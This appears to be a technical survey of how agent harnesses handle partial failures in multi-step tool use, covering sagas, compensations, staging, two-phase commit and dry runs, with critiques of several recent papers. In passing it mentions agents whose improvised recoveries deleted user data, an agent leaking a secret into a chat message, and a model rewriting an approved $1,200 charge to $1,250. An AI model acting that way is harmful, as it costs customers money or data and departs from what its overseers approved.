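| It never ran and never will | Nothing to refund, correct result | The company gives away $1,200 |
| It ran, and the search shows it | Customer repaid | Customer repaid |
| It ran, but the search lags behind | No refund, customer has lost $1,200 | Customer repaid |
| It will run at 12:15 | No refund, customer will lose $1,200 | Customer repaid before the charge |

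arc42's *Saga pattern*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, calls the late charge a timeout race. It is an especially bad outcome for the customer. If the licence step came first, the harness has already taken the extension back, and the journal lists the renewal as fully compensated.

So the harness should find out what happened to the charge before deciding on the refund. If the service supports idempotency keys, the harness can resend the charge with its original key until it gets a definite result, then issue the refund if the charge succeeded. Resending may itself cause the charge, but it stops the delayed original request from charging the card later, as long as the service still has the key stored. After a refund, the customer sees both the charge and the refund, and the company may pay a fee.

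Without keys, the harness has to wait before it looks for the charge, just as it would before a retry. If the service doesn't document how long a request can stay pending, the charge could still arrive after any fixed deadline, so the harness has to keep the refund open and check periodically, or hand the case to a person.

A payment service could solve this more cleanly by accepting a cancellation for a key it has not yet received. It would store the cancellation and reject the matching charge on arrival. A caller can't build this alone, because only the service receives the late request.

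A charge may also stop halfway, with the card debited and the invoice still open. The refund then has to reverse a payment that the service's records may not show as complete. Sah and colleagues found such half-finished changes the hardest to recover from.

### When a model plans the steps

Developers can't write out an agent's saga in advance, as they can for an ordinary workflow, but they can register a compensation for each tool. For example, whenever the agent calls the charging tool, the harness adds a refund to its list of compensations. It then uses the order of calls in the journal to determine the order for undoing them. The other option is to work out the compensation after a failure, usually by asking a model.

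The harness also needs permission to run the compensation. By the time a refund is necessary, the approval that covered the charge may have expired. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy allowing an action should also name and authorise its compensation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that classified 435 works, found only 27 with any way to roll back, and none that tested undoing a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

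It is also hard to decide which steps belong to the failed task. If an agent renews subscriptions for two customers in one session and the second renewal fails, the first customer should not get a refund. A workflow written by a developer clearly separates the two renewals, but a log of tool calls does not unless the harness labels each call with its task.

### SagaLLM: planning first, then running a saga

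*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has the agent plan everything first, so the sequence of steps is known before any of them run. In the paper's travel example, a model proposes itineraries and the user picks one. The system then turns the bookings into a saga, which pairs each booking with a cancellation. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones and sends an error report to the planner, which revises the affected part of the trip.

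SagaLLM keeps three kinds of records outside the model's conversation: the task's data, the operations performed and the reasons for them, and the dependencies between operations. The dependencies show, for example, which other bookings a cancelled flight affects. Separate agents with short contexts check each result, because a model in a long conversation may lose track of earlier constraints.

The evaluation tested planning but not the undoing of completed steps. Chang and Geng compared schedules from Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, a planning benchmark they also built. In one problem, a traffic alert at 1:00 p.m. disrupts the journey to a wedding. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although under the original schedule he had arrived there by 12:40. An agent that loses track of a completed step like this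 can't be relied on to compensate for it.

These are individual cases, without success rates over repeated runs, and they involved no real bookings or payments. SagaLLM's "compensation" for the traffic alert recalculates the remaining driving time, which revises a plan rather than counteracting a committed effect. The paper claims that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but it also describes o1's schedule as feasible. SagaLLM is useful mainly as an early design for combining sagas with agents.

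### Robust Agent Compensation: undoing from a log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let the agent choose its steps freely and build the saga from what it did. RAC intercepts each tool call and records it in a log as pending, then as completed or failed. After a failure, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the error may be temporary, it repeats the call, with pauses between attempts.
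2. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If that fails too, it reconstructs the order of calls from the log and compensates them in reverse.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide how to continue.

To find the compensation for a tool, RAC first looks in the agent's configuration. If it finds none there, it checks the tool's MCP description for a field called `x-compensation-tool`, which names another tool on the same server. For example, a flight-booking tool might name the cancellation tool. This field is Perera and colleagues' extension of MCP. As a last resort, RAC asks a language model to identify the compensation. RAC also needs the right arguments for the compensation, such as the confirmation number from the booking's response, and a model can work out which earlier value to use.

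If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every such tool would block harmless operations such as printing text. But the default also applies to tools that send email, so RAC could finish a rollback without dealing with a receipt that the customer has already read. RAC also undoes everything in its log, which is too broad for an agent that serves two customers in one session.

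As described, RAC handles ambiguous outcomes poorly. It first responds to a temporary error by repeating the call, and the paper doesn't mention checking whether the first call succeeded or using an idempotency key. If the charge went through but the response was lost, RAC would charge the card again. The retry uses the same log entry as the original call, so a later rollback might refund only one of the two charges. If no retry gets a response, RAC has no payment number to give the refund tool.

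When a compensation fails, RAC's published procedure stops and reports the error. If three steps need undoing and the first compensation fails, the procedure would leave the other two steps in place, whereas Temporal's sample code would still try to undo them.

#### What the tests found

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary LangGraph agent, the same agent with instructions and examples for recovery, and SagaLLM. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most tests and ran each problem three times. SagaLLM's published code did not run properly, so they repaired it using the description in its paper, and their SagaLLM results apply to the repaired version.

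The first benchmark was τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An agent can succeed by completing the request or by handing it over without leaving unwanted effects. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, about the same as SagaLLM. But on telecom tasks, RAC completed 99% of requests and SagaLLM only 2%, because SagaLLM nearly always handed them over. To do this, RAC used 176,000 tokens per task, compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

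These tasks rarely require an agent to undo anything, so Perera and colleagues added three tasks with failures that the instructions don't mention. They also ran these with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded.

| Task | Model | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for a while | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
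| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for good | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the flight task, where the agent has to cancel the first two bookings once the third fails, clearly tests compensation. In the task with permanent machine failures, RAC succeeded with Gemini without running any compensations. The main evidence that RAC can undo completed steps is therefore two successes in six runs.

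Perera and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's failures on the flight task to hallucination. Three runs per model are too few to show that the stronger model was worse. If two successes were distributed at random among the six runs, Gemini would get both one time in five. RAC recorded 15 compensations on this task with Gemini, although three clean runs would need only six. The agent may have tried again after each rollback, booking and cancelling the same flights several times. Real airlines could charge a cancellation fee each time.

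The paper's main claim is that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than SagaLLM in speed and token use on complex problems. The gap is larger on the wedding problem without disruptions, where RAC used 10,000 tokens and SagaLLM 250,000. But RAC used more tokens on the flight task, 189,000 compared with SagaLLM's 95,000. SagaLLM's token use rose steeply when it had to keep replanning. In one test of permanent machine failures, with no limits set, it used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. The paper's tables are also inconsistent on one problem, planning a Thanksgiving dinner, where RAC with Gemini succeeds three times in one table and once in another.

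### Who should choose the compensation

In most of these tests, a language model chose RAC's compensations. Perera and colleagues also ran some tasks with compensation pairs defined by hand. Both versions succeeded in all three runs of each machine task, but the flight task, where the choice matters most, had no hand-defined version. The experiment therefore can't show which approach undoes completed steps more reliably.

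A developer who defines a pair in advance can test it before anything goes wrong, including what happens when the undo step runs twice or finds nothing to undo. A model has to choose an undo tool during a failure, and a tool's name can mislead it. To undo a licence extension, it might pick a tool called `cancel_subscription`, which would also end the months the customer had already paid for. The call would succeed, so RAC would record the step as compensated. Improvised repairs go wrong in practice, and some of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found deleted the user's data.

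*EvoUndo* (2026) concludes more optimistically that language models can reliably write recovery programs if the language used for them fits the structure of the state. But it studied agents that modify their own harness in isolated sandboxes. A payment service does not let a caller inspect and restore its internal state, so the result may not extend to refunds.

Fixed pairs also have a weakness, because the right remedy can depend on the situation. If the licence step fails because the customer has moved to a new account, the customer probably wants the licence on that account, not a refund. A model can infer this from the conversation, but a fixed rule would issue the refund anyway. This is a reason to let the model or a person decide whether to undo the completed steps, but to use a tested pair to undo them. Microsoft likewise recommends pausing for human review when a case is ambiguous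 or has a high impact.

A model could still suggest pairs for tools that have none, and a developer could review them before the agent is used. Tools that can't be compensated need an explicit label, so that they aren't mistaken for harmless tools just because they have no pair. The harness can then run those tools last, or delay their effects until the rest of the task is ready.

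## Holding effects back until the whole task can commit

If the licence service rejects the extension before the agent has charged the card or sent an email, there is nothing to refund or correct. A harness can arrange this by staging, which means holding effects back until the whole task is ready to commit. When the agent asks to send the receipt, the harness stores the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If a later step fails, the harness deletes the unsent email.

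Staging also helps prevent duplicates. If the agent asks for the same receipt twice, both requests are in one list, and the harness can drop one before sending anything. But the harness still has to release the effects over the same unreliable network.

### What a database commit guarantees

Database transactions offer four guarantees, which engineers call ACID: atomicity (all changes happen or none do), consistency (the result obeys the database's rules), isolation (concurrent transactions do not interfere with each other) and durability (committed changes survive failures). If the charge, the licence and the receipt were rows in one database, a single commit would complete the renewal.

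Two-phase commit extends atomicity to several systems:

1. A coordinator asks every participant to prepare.
2. Each participant saves its change durably, without making it visible, and votes yes or no. A yes is a promise to commit on request, even after a crash.
3. If all vote yes, the coordinator records the decision and tells everyone to commit. Otherwise it tells everyone to abort.

A lost message in step 3 does no lasting harm, because the participant still has its prepared change and can request the decision again. But if the coordinator crashes, a participant that voted yes can't safely commit or abort on its own, and it may have to keep its data locked until the coordinator returns.

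For the renewal, the payment service would have to prepare a $1,200 charge and wait, and the mail service would have to promise it can deliver the receipt. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, point out that ordinary web interfaces and mail servers offer no such protocol, and that software above the tools can't add it. Some services offer a weaker version, Try-Confirm-Cancel, in which the caller reserves something and later confirms or cancels it. A card hold works this way, but email has no equivalent.

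### The outbox

A company can still use an ordinary commit for the part of the work in its own database. Munjal advises saving an email as a pending job together with the main record, a pattern known as a transactional outbox. In the renewal, one transaction changes the licence's expiry date and adds a row for the receipt email. A separate worker later reads the row, sends the email and marks the row as sent. The company therefore can't extend the licence without queuing the receipt, or send a receipt for an extension that it rolled back.

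The worker can still send the email more than once if it crashes between sending it and marking the row. Marking the row first would avoid the duplicate, but a crash before sending would lose the receipt. If the mail service accepts idempotency keys, the worker can use the row's identifier as the key.

### Which effects can wait

Atomix is a runtime that sits between an agent and its tools. It sorts effects by whether it can delay them and whether it can undo them.

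| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Expiry date in the company's own database | Stores the change and reports it as staged | Applies the change | Discards it |
| Reversible | Refundable charge | Makes the call and returns the real response | Keeps the effect | Runs the compensation |
| Irreversible | Receipt by email | Holds the call and reports it as queued | Makes the call | Drops it |

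Atomix therefore handles reversible effects like a saga, and outsiders can see them before the task commits. If Atomix aborts a renewal because some data changed and then retries, the customer may see a charge, a refund and another charge, which counts as a duplicate effect.

An optional fourth class covers payment services that accept idempotency keys. Atomix also calls these services immediately, without requiring a custom compensation. The key prevents a duplicate charge, but it doesn't refund the original charge if the licence step fails.

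### The renewal from staging to commit

A more cautious harness can also hold back the charge. If the company runs its own licence database, the harness can prepare the new expiry date without publishing it.

1. The agent requests the extension, the charge and the receipt. The harness stores each request with its key.
2. The harness closes the list, so the agent can't add an effect during the checks.
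3. It validates the whole list. The account must exist, the licence must not have changed since the agent read it, the amount must match the invoice, and there must be exactly one charge and one receipt.
4. It records the decision to commit in its journal and sends the charge.
5. If the charge succeeds, it publishes the new expiry date and adds the receipt to the outbox in one database transaction.
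6. The outbox worker sends the receipt.

| Where the run stops | What the customer has | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the charge | Nothing new | Discards the list or resumes |
| While it waits for the payment service | No charge, one charge or one still to come | Settles the charge, using its saved key |
| After the charge, before step 5 commits | A charge but no extension | Publishes the staged extension |
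| After step 5, before the email | A charge and an extension | Lets the outbox worker send the receipt |

**Once the payment service executes the charge, a failure can again leave partial effects.** If the bank declines the card, the harness can still discard everything else. After a successful charge, the harness has to finish the remaining steps or issue a refund, so the charge is the pivot, as in a saga.

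The order of release matters too. Atomix's published algorithm releases effects in the order the agent requested them. If it held both calls and the agent had requested the receipt before the charge, a declined card would leave the customer with a receipt for a payment that never happened.

The earlier calculation of ten steps, each with a 1% chance of failing for good, left partial effects in about 8.6% of runs. Suppose that 0.8 of that percentage point comes from problems that appear before release, such as bad arguments or a missing approval, and 0.2 from the release itself. With every effect staged, partial effects require all ten steps to get through preparation, the first release to succeed and one of the other nine to fail:

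0.992¹⁰ × 0.998 × (1 − 0.998⁹) ≈ 0.016.

The rate falls to about 1.6%. The split is an assumption, and staging would help less if most failures came from the services at release.

### Keeping changes open for a person to accept

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for undo in agent runtimes. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed code or command. GoEX therefore lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse the action.

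For databases, GoEX lets the user choose between two ways to undo an agent's changes. The first is to make the changes inside a transaction and leave it open until the user commits or rolls back. This gives a reliable undo, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. The second is to commit at once and have a language model write the reverse operation. This avoids the wait, but the reverse operation may be wrong. GoEX tests it in an isolated container on a small mock database, which the model also generates, so the test may miss a problem that depends on the real data.

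For web services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their undo calls, and queries a model for the undo call when the table has no entry. It then records whether the undo worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once", though that one error could be a wrong refund. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the listed calls.

GoEX restricts the agent's credentials to limit the damage from actions that can't be undone. It searches the user's request for the names of services and gives the agent access only to those. This could keep an agent that should send a Slack message away from the user's bank, but it wouldn't stop the renewal agent from emailing a duplicate receipt, because that agent needs access to email. Patil and colleagues present a design and an implementation but don't measure how often undo or restricted credentials work.

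### Waiting for earlier work on the same record

While the renewal's effects are waiting, somebody else may change the licence. Atomix gives each tool call an increasing number, called an epoch, and keeps a "frontier" for every resource. The program that coordinates the agents moves a resource's frontier to epoch *e* only when all transactions with a lower epoch that touch the resource have finished. If *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that a transaction *T* reads or changes, and *e*(*T*) is its highest epoch, *T* may commit only when

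frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

Suppose a support agent is changing the licence in a transaction with epoch 3, and the renewal has epoch 5. The licence's frontier can't reach 5 until the support agent's transaction commits or aborts, so the renewal waits. If the support agent's transaction commits, the licence moves from version 7 to version 8. Atomix then detects that the renewal agent read version 7, aborts the renewal and retries it with the new data. Renewals of other licences don't have to wait.

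The frontier covers only work that the coordinating program knows about, so it doesn't rule out a late commit. If a charge times out and the program counts the call as finished, the request may still be in the payment service's queue.

#### Results with injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1, using 30 tasks per setting. Each tool call could fail in several ways, including a lost response, a duplicate delivery or a failed compensation. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or unresolved effects. The researchers compared Atomix with simplified alternatives that they built themselves.

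| Method | 10% fault rate | 30% fault rate | Faults in bursts, about 12% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 67% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 40% | 3% | 60% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 43% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 60% |

Atomix's lead over checkpoint replay could be due to chance. In a larger comparison with 114 runs per method, Atomix succeeded in 58.8% of runs and checkpoint replay in 53.5% (*p* ≈ 0.50). When faults came in bursts, agents without protection succeeded in 18 of 30 runs and those with Atomix in 20. Real failures often cluster during outages, so the columns with independent faults may overstate the benefit.

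The results also conflict on which faults Atomix helps with, so its advantage depends on the tasks as well as the type of fault. On τ-bench, with only lost acknowledgements, Atomix achieved 63% clean success, compared with 43% for the saga and 30% without protection. With only redelivery, it achieved 67%, slightly below the saga (70%) and no protection (73%). In a synthetic test with a 30% fault rate, Atomix and the saga both reached 98% with lost acknowledgements, but with redelivery Atomix reached 100% and the saga 17%.

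The evidence for holding back irreversible effects is clearer. In 500 trials, a workflow aborted because of a problem such as a tool failure, outdated data or a timeout, and should not have sent its email. The email still went out in all 500 trials without protection, 400 with the saga, 200 with checkpoint replay and none with Atomix. It also never went out with Try-Confirm-Cancel or a method that combined locks, a log and rollback. In another 500 trials where the email should have been sent, every method sent it. The protection therefore comes from holding the email back, which other designs can do too. Atomix's advantage over Try-Confirm-Cancel and the combined method was that it needed less code per tool, about 17 lines compared with roughly 50 and 30 respectively.

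In a combined test, four agents worked on two orders, with faults and an irreversible confirmation. At the 30% fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean, statistically tied with the three best alternatives at 62–63%. Without protection, 17% were clean.

The bookkeeping takes little time, at 7.7 microseconds per step compared with 0.8 without protection, but waiting can take much longer. The paper's headline result of zero waiting comes from synthetic tests. With a real model call between reading and writing, Atomix waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for a lock on the whole workflow.

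### Checking the task as a whole

Atomix controls when a transaction may commit but doesn't check whether the changes in it make sense. Before Mohammadi and colleagues added a separate check, it committed invalid changes in all 22 trials that included them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres its design on that check. In its example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for a team's chat channel. Each call looks reasonable alone, but the message may expose the secret. Cordon makes file changes in a private copy, where the agent can read them as if they were real, and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results were used in each change or message. Before committing, it checks the whole chain against the user's permissions and the company's rules. In the renewal, a suitable rule could catch a charge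 whose amount came from another customer's invoice.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 workflows, which combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Agents without protection carried out the forbidden effect in all 45. Adapted versions of the existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. But every workflow was built around a violation that a check like Cordon's should catch, so they can't show how often Cordon would block legitimate work. On subsets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% either way on Terminal-Bench.

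These tests measure policy violations, but the rollback test is more relevant to partial effects. In all 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon restored the files well enough for the task to continue, while resetting and cleaning a Git repository succeeded in 12. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, but its complete recovery took 179 milliseconds, compared with 111 for the Git method.

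Excluding waits for approval, Cordon's transaction work took up 22–23% of the running time, yet tasks finished 25–28% faster than without it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stopping unsafe runs before they made more model calls. A harmless renewal would still spend time on the transaction work but wouldn't get that saving. With approval waits included, runs in which a person approved every request averaged 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 for the plain agent.

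*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) interprets ACID more broadly. Under its version of atomicity, effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed, and otherwise the system rolls them back or compensates for them. This guarantee is weaker than a database's because others may see an effect before the system compensates for it. Consistency allows the agent to take different routes as long as the result meets the task's conditions. Isolation separates parallel agents and failed attempts, and durability preserves results and evidence outside the model's context.

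Sun and colleagues built a data-analysis agent that works in cycles of exploration, execution and validation. If a cycle passes validation, the agent keeps its files and memory. Otherwise it discards both and retries up to twice. Validation uses execution errors, criticism from a language model and a measure of confidence in the generated code. For *n* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, a small local model computes

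*c* = exp((1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ)),

where *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that it gives each token in its context. It does this with and without the evidence from exploration. If the evidence makes little difference to *c*, the code may not be using it, and the agent tries again.

On the 104 tasks of KramaBench, a data-analysis benchmark, the agent scored 74.6% with Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code using the same model. With GLM-5.2, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. The paper's headline improvement of "10.6%" is the difference in percentage points with Qwen3.5 only. In one of the benchmark's six domains, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and memory. This supports discarding failed work, but the experiment involved files and analysis, not charges or emails that the agent would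 have to take back.

### When the next step needs a real response

An agent that requests a staged charge learns only that the request is queued. If the emailed receipt has to include the payment number, the harness can leave a placeholder and fill it in at release. A placeholder isn't enough if the agent's next step depends on the result of the charge, such as when it has to ask the customer for another card because the bank declined the first.

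A hold on the card would give the agent a real response before any money moves. Without a hold, the harness has to make the charge during the task and treat the remaining steps as a second transaction. Atomix returns real responses for reversible calls because it makes them immediately, but an irreversible call must either wait or commit early.

Once part of a task has committed, repeating an earlier step can be harmful. Suppose the agent looks up a price, charges $1,200 and then discovers that the lookup used an outdated price list. If the harness restores and repeats only the lookup, the agent may get a price of $1,000 while the charge remains $1,200.

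*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that checks for this conflict. The runtime restores a failed step only if it can identify the step uniquely, has a checkpoint belonging to that step, and can confine the restore to it. It also requires that no later step that has committed used the failed step's output, and that the developer's rules allow the rollback. The runtime chooses the latest checkpoint that meets these conditions, and reruns the whole task if none does.

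Yang and colleagues tested 21 navigation, scheduling and diagnosis cases, five times each, in which agents had to recover from a failure without losing committed work. Returning to the start of the failed step never worked. DART always recovered and typically repeated one or two actions. Rerunning the whole task also worked, but typically repeated 16 to 29 actions. In a wider audit of 47 decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers' own checks found no mistakes. The bookkeeping added 19 to 46 milliseconds to runs without failures. Developers have to define the steps, their outputs and the permitted rollbacks in advance.

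The paper calls its fallback of rerunning the whole task "always safe", but this can repeat outside effects. Rerunning the renewal, for example, would charge the card again unless the payment service recognised the original key. A harness can use DART to determine when not to restore a step locally. In those cases, it should reconcile or compensate for the committed effects before it repeats anything.

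### When an effect has the wrong label

Staging relies on developers to classify each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email in their test, it escaped in 300 of 500 trials. They also introduced other errors, each in 200 trials:

- With the wrong class for an effect, 17 irreversible effects escaped.
- When the list of affected resources was too narrow, agents made 66 conflicting changes.
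- With a missing compensation, 35 irreversible effects escaped.
- When the list of resources was too broad, nothing escaped and no changes conflicted, although such a list can make agents wait unnecessarily.

These errors suggest that a harness should, by default, hold back calls to any tool that nobody has classified. Perera and colleagues' RAC instead treats a tool without a compensation as harmless. Holding calls back will sometimes stall an agent that needs a response, but a stall is easier to notice and correct than an email that has already gone out.

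An agent may also bypass the classification. For example, a script it runs might send an email, which the harness would classify only as "run command". Atomix covers only calls that pass through its adapters. Cordon runs commands in a sandbox without network access by default, and either rejects tools whose effects it can't describe or records them as violations.

### When a release times out

If the checks pass and the harness sends the receipt email but never gets a response, staging doesn't show whether the email went out. Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which failed. After a crash, Cordon resends an effect it had already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise it leaves the case for an audit or compensation.

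If the mail service ignores keys, Atomix's retries may send a second receipt, while Cordon's rule may result in none being sent. So the choice between at-least-once and at-most-once delivery remains, but it now applies to releases that have already passed validation.

Published tests provide little evidence on this case. Chen and colleagues did not inject lost responses at release. Mohammadi and colleagues killed their process at four points around an effect, 50 times each, and found no duplicates. But their test used an adapter backed by a local SQLite database, which is easier to check after a restart than an outside mail service.

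Staging makes safe retries easier because the harness already has the exact request and can save its key before the first attempt. The model can't reword the receipt between attempts. Atomix's published adapters can lose this benefit because most of their keys include the epoch, and an aborted transaction gets a new epoch when it runs again. If a charge went through without being confirmed, the rerun would send it again under a new key. A key based on the task and step would avoid this.

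## Previewing actions before they run

Staging holds effects back after the agent has requested them. A harness can also do a dry run, which reports an action's likely result without carrying it out. A dry run of the renewal might show that the customer has already paid the $1,200, or that the licence service would reject the extension. Developers use "dry run" for several different checks, some of which would miss both problems.

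### Four kinds of dry run

The narrowest kind of preview checks only whether the caller has permission. Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual servers, accepts a `DryRun` parameter on its requests. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, EC2 then checks authorisation without carrying out the operation. It returns `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. AWS's encryption key service has a similar option, which AWS says also checks the request's parameters.

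AWS says `DryRunOperation` means that the request would have succeeded, but a permitted request can still fail. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* describes launches that fail because the chosen location has no spare capacity. AWS also lists `DryRunOperation` as an error code, so a harness that passes every error to the model as a failure would make a successful check look like a refusal.

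A second kind of preview computes the changes an action would make. Developers use HashiCorp's Terraform to manage cloud infrastructure by describing the servers and databases they want in a configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes that would make them match. A developer can then spot an unintended change, such as deleting a database.

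Terraform doesn't attempt the changes while planning, so a service may still refuse one later. In *Created resources not saved in the state, how to recover?*, Isakdl describes a run that created several resources on Google's cloud before Google rejected a setting because it referred to something that did not exist. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* warns that Terraform does not automatically roll back a partly completed run.

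Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, offers a third kind. In a dry run, its server puts the request through every normal stage except storage. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server fills in defaults, applies the installation's own rules, validates the result and returns the object it would have saved. Some generated values, such as identifiers, will differ in the real run. A dry run requires the same permission as the real request, so a company can't use Kubernetes permissions to let an agent preview a change but not make it.

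Some of the server's checks have side effects. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document for this feature, gives the example of a quota check that reduces the remaining quota. Such checks need to recognise a dry run and leave everything unchanged. If a check might still have side effects, Kubernetes rejects the dry run. According to Knative, a system that runs on Kubernetes, a dry run starts no programs and contacts no external systems. It can therefore pass even if the program would fail to start.

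The fourth kind of preview carries out the action in a copy, or in a database transaction that the harness then rolls back. In the PostgreSQL database, the `EXPLAIN` command shows how a statement would be executed. Adding the `ANALYZE` option makes it execute the statement, so using it to preview a `DELETE` can delete data. The PostgreSQL manual page hosted by Crunchy Data recommends wrapping such a command in a transaction and rolling it back.

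Rolling back a preview doesn't restore everything. Many databases number their invoices with a counter called a sequence, and PostgreSQL doesn't return a used number after a rollback. If the preview uses invoice number 5001, the real invoice becomes 5002. PostgreSQL developer Lane warns more generally, in *Re: Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, that not all side effects of a query can be rolled back. Running the preview on a copy protects the original data, but a copy of a payment system can't show whether the customer's bank would accept the charge.

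The table applies the four kinds to problems with the renewal, assuming that the services involved support them.

| Problem | Permission check | Computed list of changes | Processing without saving | Rolled-back transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may not make charges | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| The customer has already paid | Missed | Found | Found if a rule forbids a second charge | Found if a rule forbids a second charge |
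| The customer's account no longer exists | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Two steps create the same invoice | Missed | Found | Missed, because the first invoice is never saved | Found if invoice numbers must be unique |
| The bank will decline the card | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Previewing the renewal

The renewal involves three separate services, so no single service can preview all of it. The harness can compute its own list of changes instead. If *D* is the set of effects that the task requires and *C* the set that already exists, the harness needs to carry out

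*D* \ *C*,

meaning everything in *D* that is not in *C*.

Suppose yesterday's run charged the card and then crashed, and an employee starts the renewal again this morning as a new job. The new job gives the charge a new idempotency key, so the payment service would accept a second charge. Before sending anything, the harness looks up each intended effect:

| Intended effect | What the harness finds | What it does |
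|---|---|---|
| One $1,200 charge for this year's invoice | A completed charge from yesterday | Drops the charge |
| Licence valid until 31 December 2027 | Valid until 31 December 2026 | Keeps the extension |
| One receipt for this year's invoice | No receipt | Keeps the email |

The customer pays once and gets the licence and the receipt. A harness that checks only after an error would have missed the first charge, because no call in the new job had failed.

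The comparison works only if each intended effect has a stable identity, such as an invoice number for the charge. The agent also has to state the licence's intended expiry date, because the current expiry date alone doesn't show whether "extend by one year" has already happened. Similarly, HashiCorp advises against using functions that generate a new identifier or the current time in a Terraform resource's settings, because the values change on every run and Terraform will always propose a change.

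A preview can also prevent partial effects by revealing that a later step would fail. For example, it can show that the customer's account no longer exists before the harness charges the card. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals that charge the customer first, about 10 needed a refund because the licence step failed permanently. If a preview could detect eight of those ten failures, only two customers would need a refund.

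Some steps are hard to preview separately. If one step creates an account and the next attaches a licence to it, a dry run of the second step fails because the account doesn't exist yet. Running both steps in order inside a transaction and then rolling it back avoids this, but only if they use the same database.

### Effects that a preview misses

A preview can't detect a request that has been sent but not yet processed. If an earlier run's charge is stuck in a queue, a new run correctly finds no charge and sends its own. The customer then pays twice, unless both requests carry the same key and the service uses it to recognise the duplicate.

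A preview also can't show whether the real run took effect if the response is lost, because it shows only the state before the harness sent the request. Running another preview after the timeout is a form of read-back and has the same limits.

The preview may also rely on incomplete records. Terraform keeps its own record of the resources it manages. After Isakdl's failed run, a new plan found nothing to update, even though the run had created resources. Isakdl later concluded that a misconfigured setup had stored the record locally and then lost it. A reply in the same thread describes another cause. If a Terraform plug-in makes several calls to create one resource, fails partway and returns only an error, Terraform has no record of any part of the resource.

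Missing permissions can have the same effect. HashiCorp's support guide explains that some services return "not found" when a caller lacks permission to read a resource. If Terraform can create the resource but not read it, every later plan will include creating it again. Similarly, an agent that can create charges but not look them up could get "not found" in every preview and charge the customer again.

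According to a reply in the forum thread *Cleanup of Terraform Apply partial fails*, rerunning Terraform after it has lost track of resources either causes an error or creates duplicates, depending on whether the service requires unique names. The reply attributes this to partial failures in general, but HashiCorp says Terraform records completed changes after an error. The problem seems to arise mainly when that record is lost or a plug-in reports the failure incorrectly.

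### Keeping the real run close to the preview

Even an accurate preview can be out of date by the time the agent acts. If a manager reviews the renewal at 9:00 and a colleague charges the customer by hand at 10:00, the agent's charge at 11:00 is a duplicate. The agent may also change the action after approval. A manager might approve a $1,200 charge, and the model might then rewrite the call with an amount of $1,250.

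A saved plan prevents the second problem. Terraform can write its planned operations to a file and later carry out exactly those operations. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* says Terraform does not then ask for confirmation, because passing it the file counts as approval. Without a saved file, Terraform computes a new plan and by default asks for approval again. An agent's harness could likewise save the complete requests when it shows them to the manager, then send them after approval without calling the model again.

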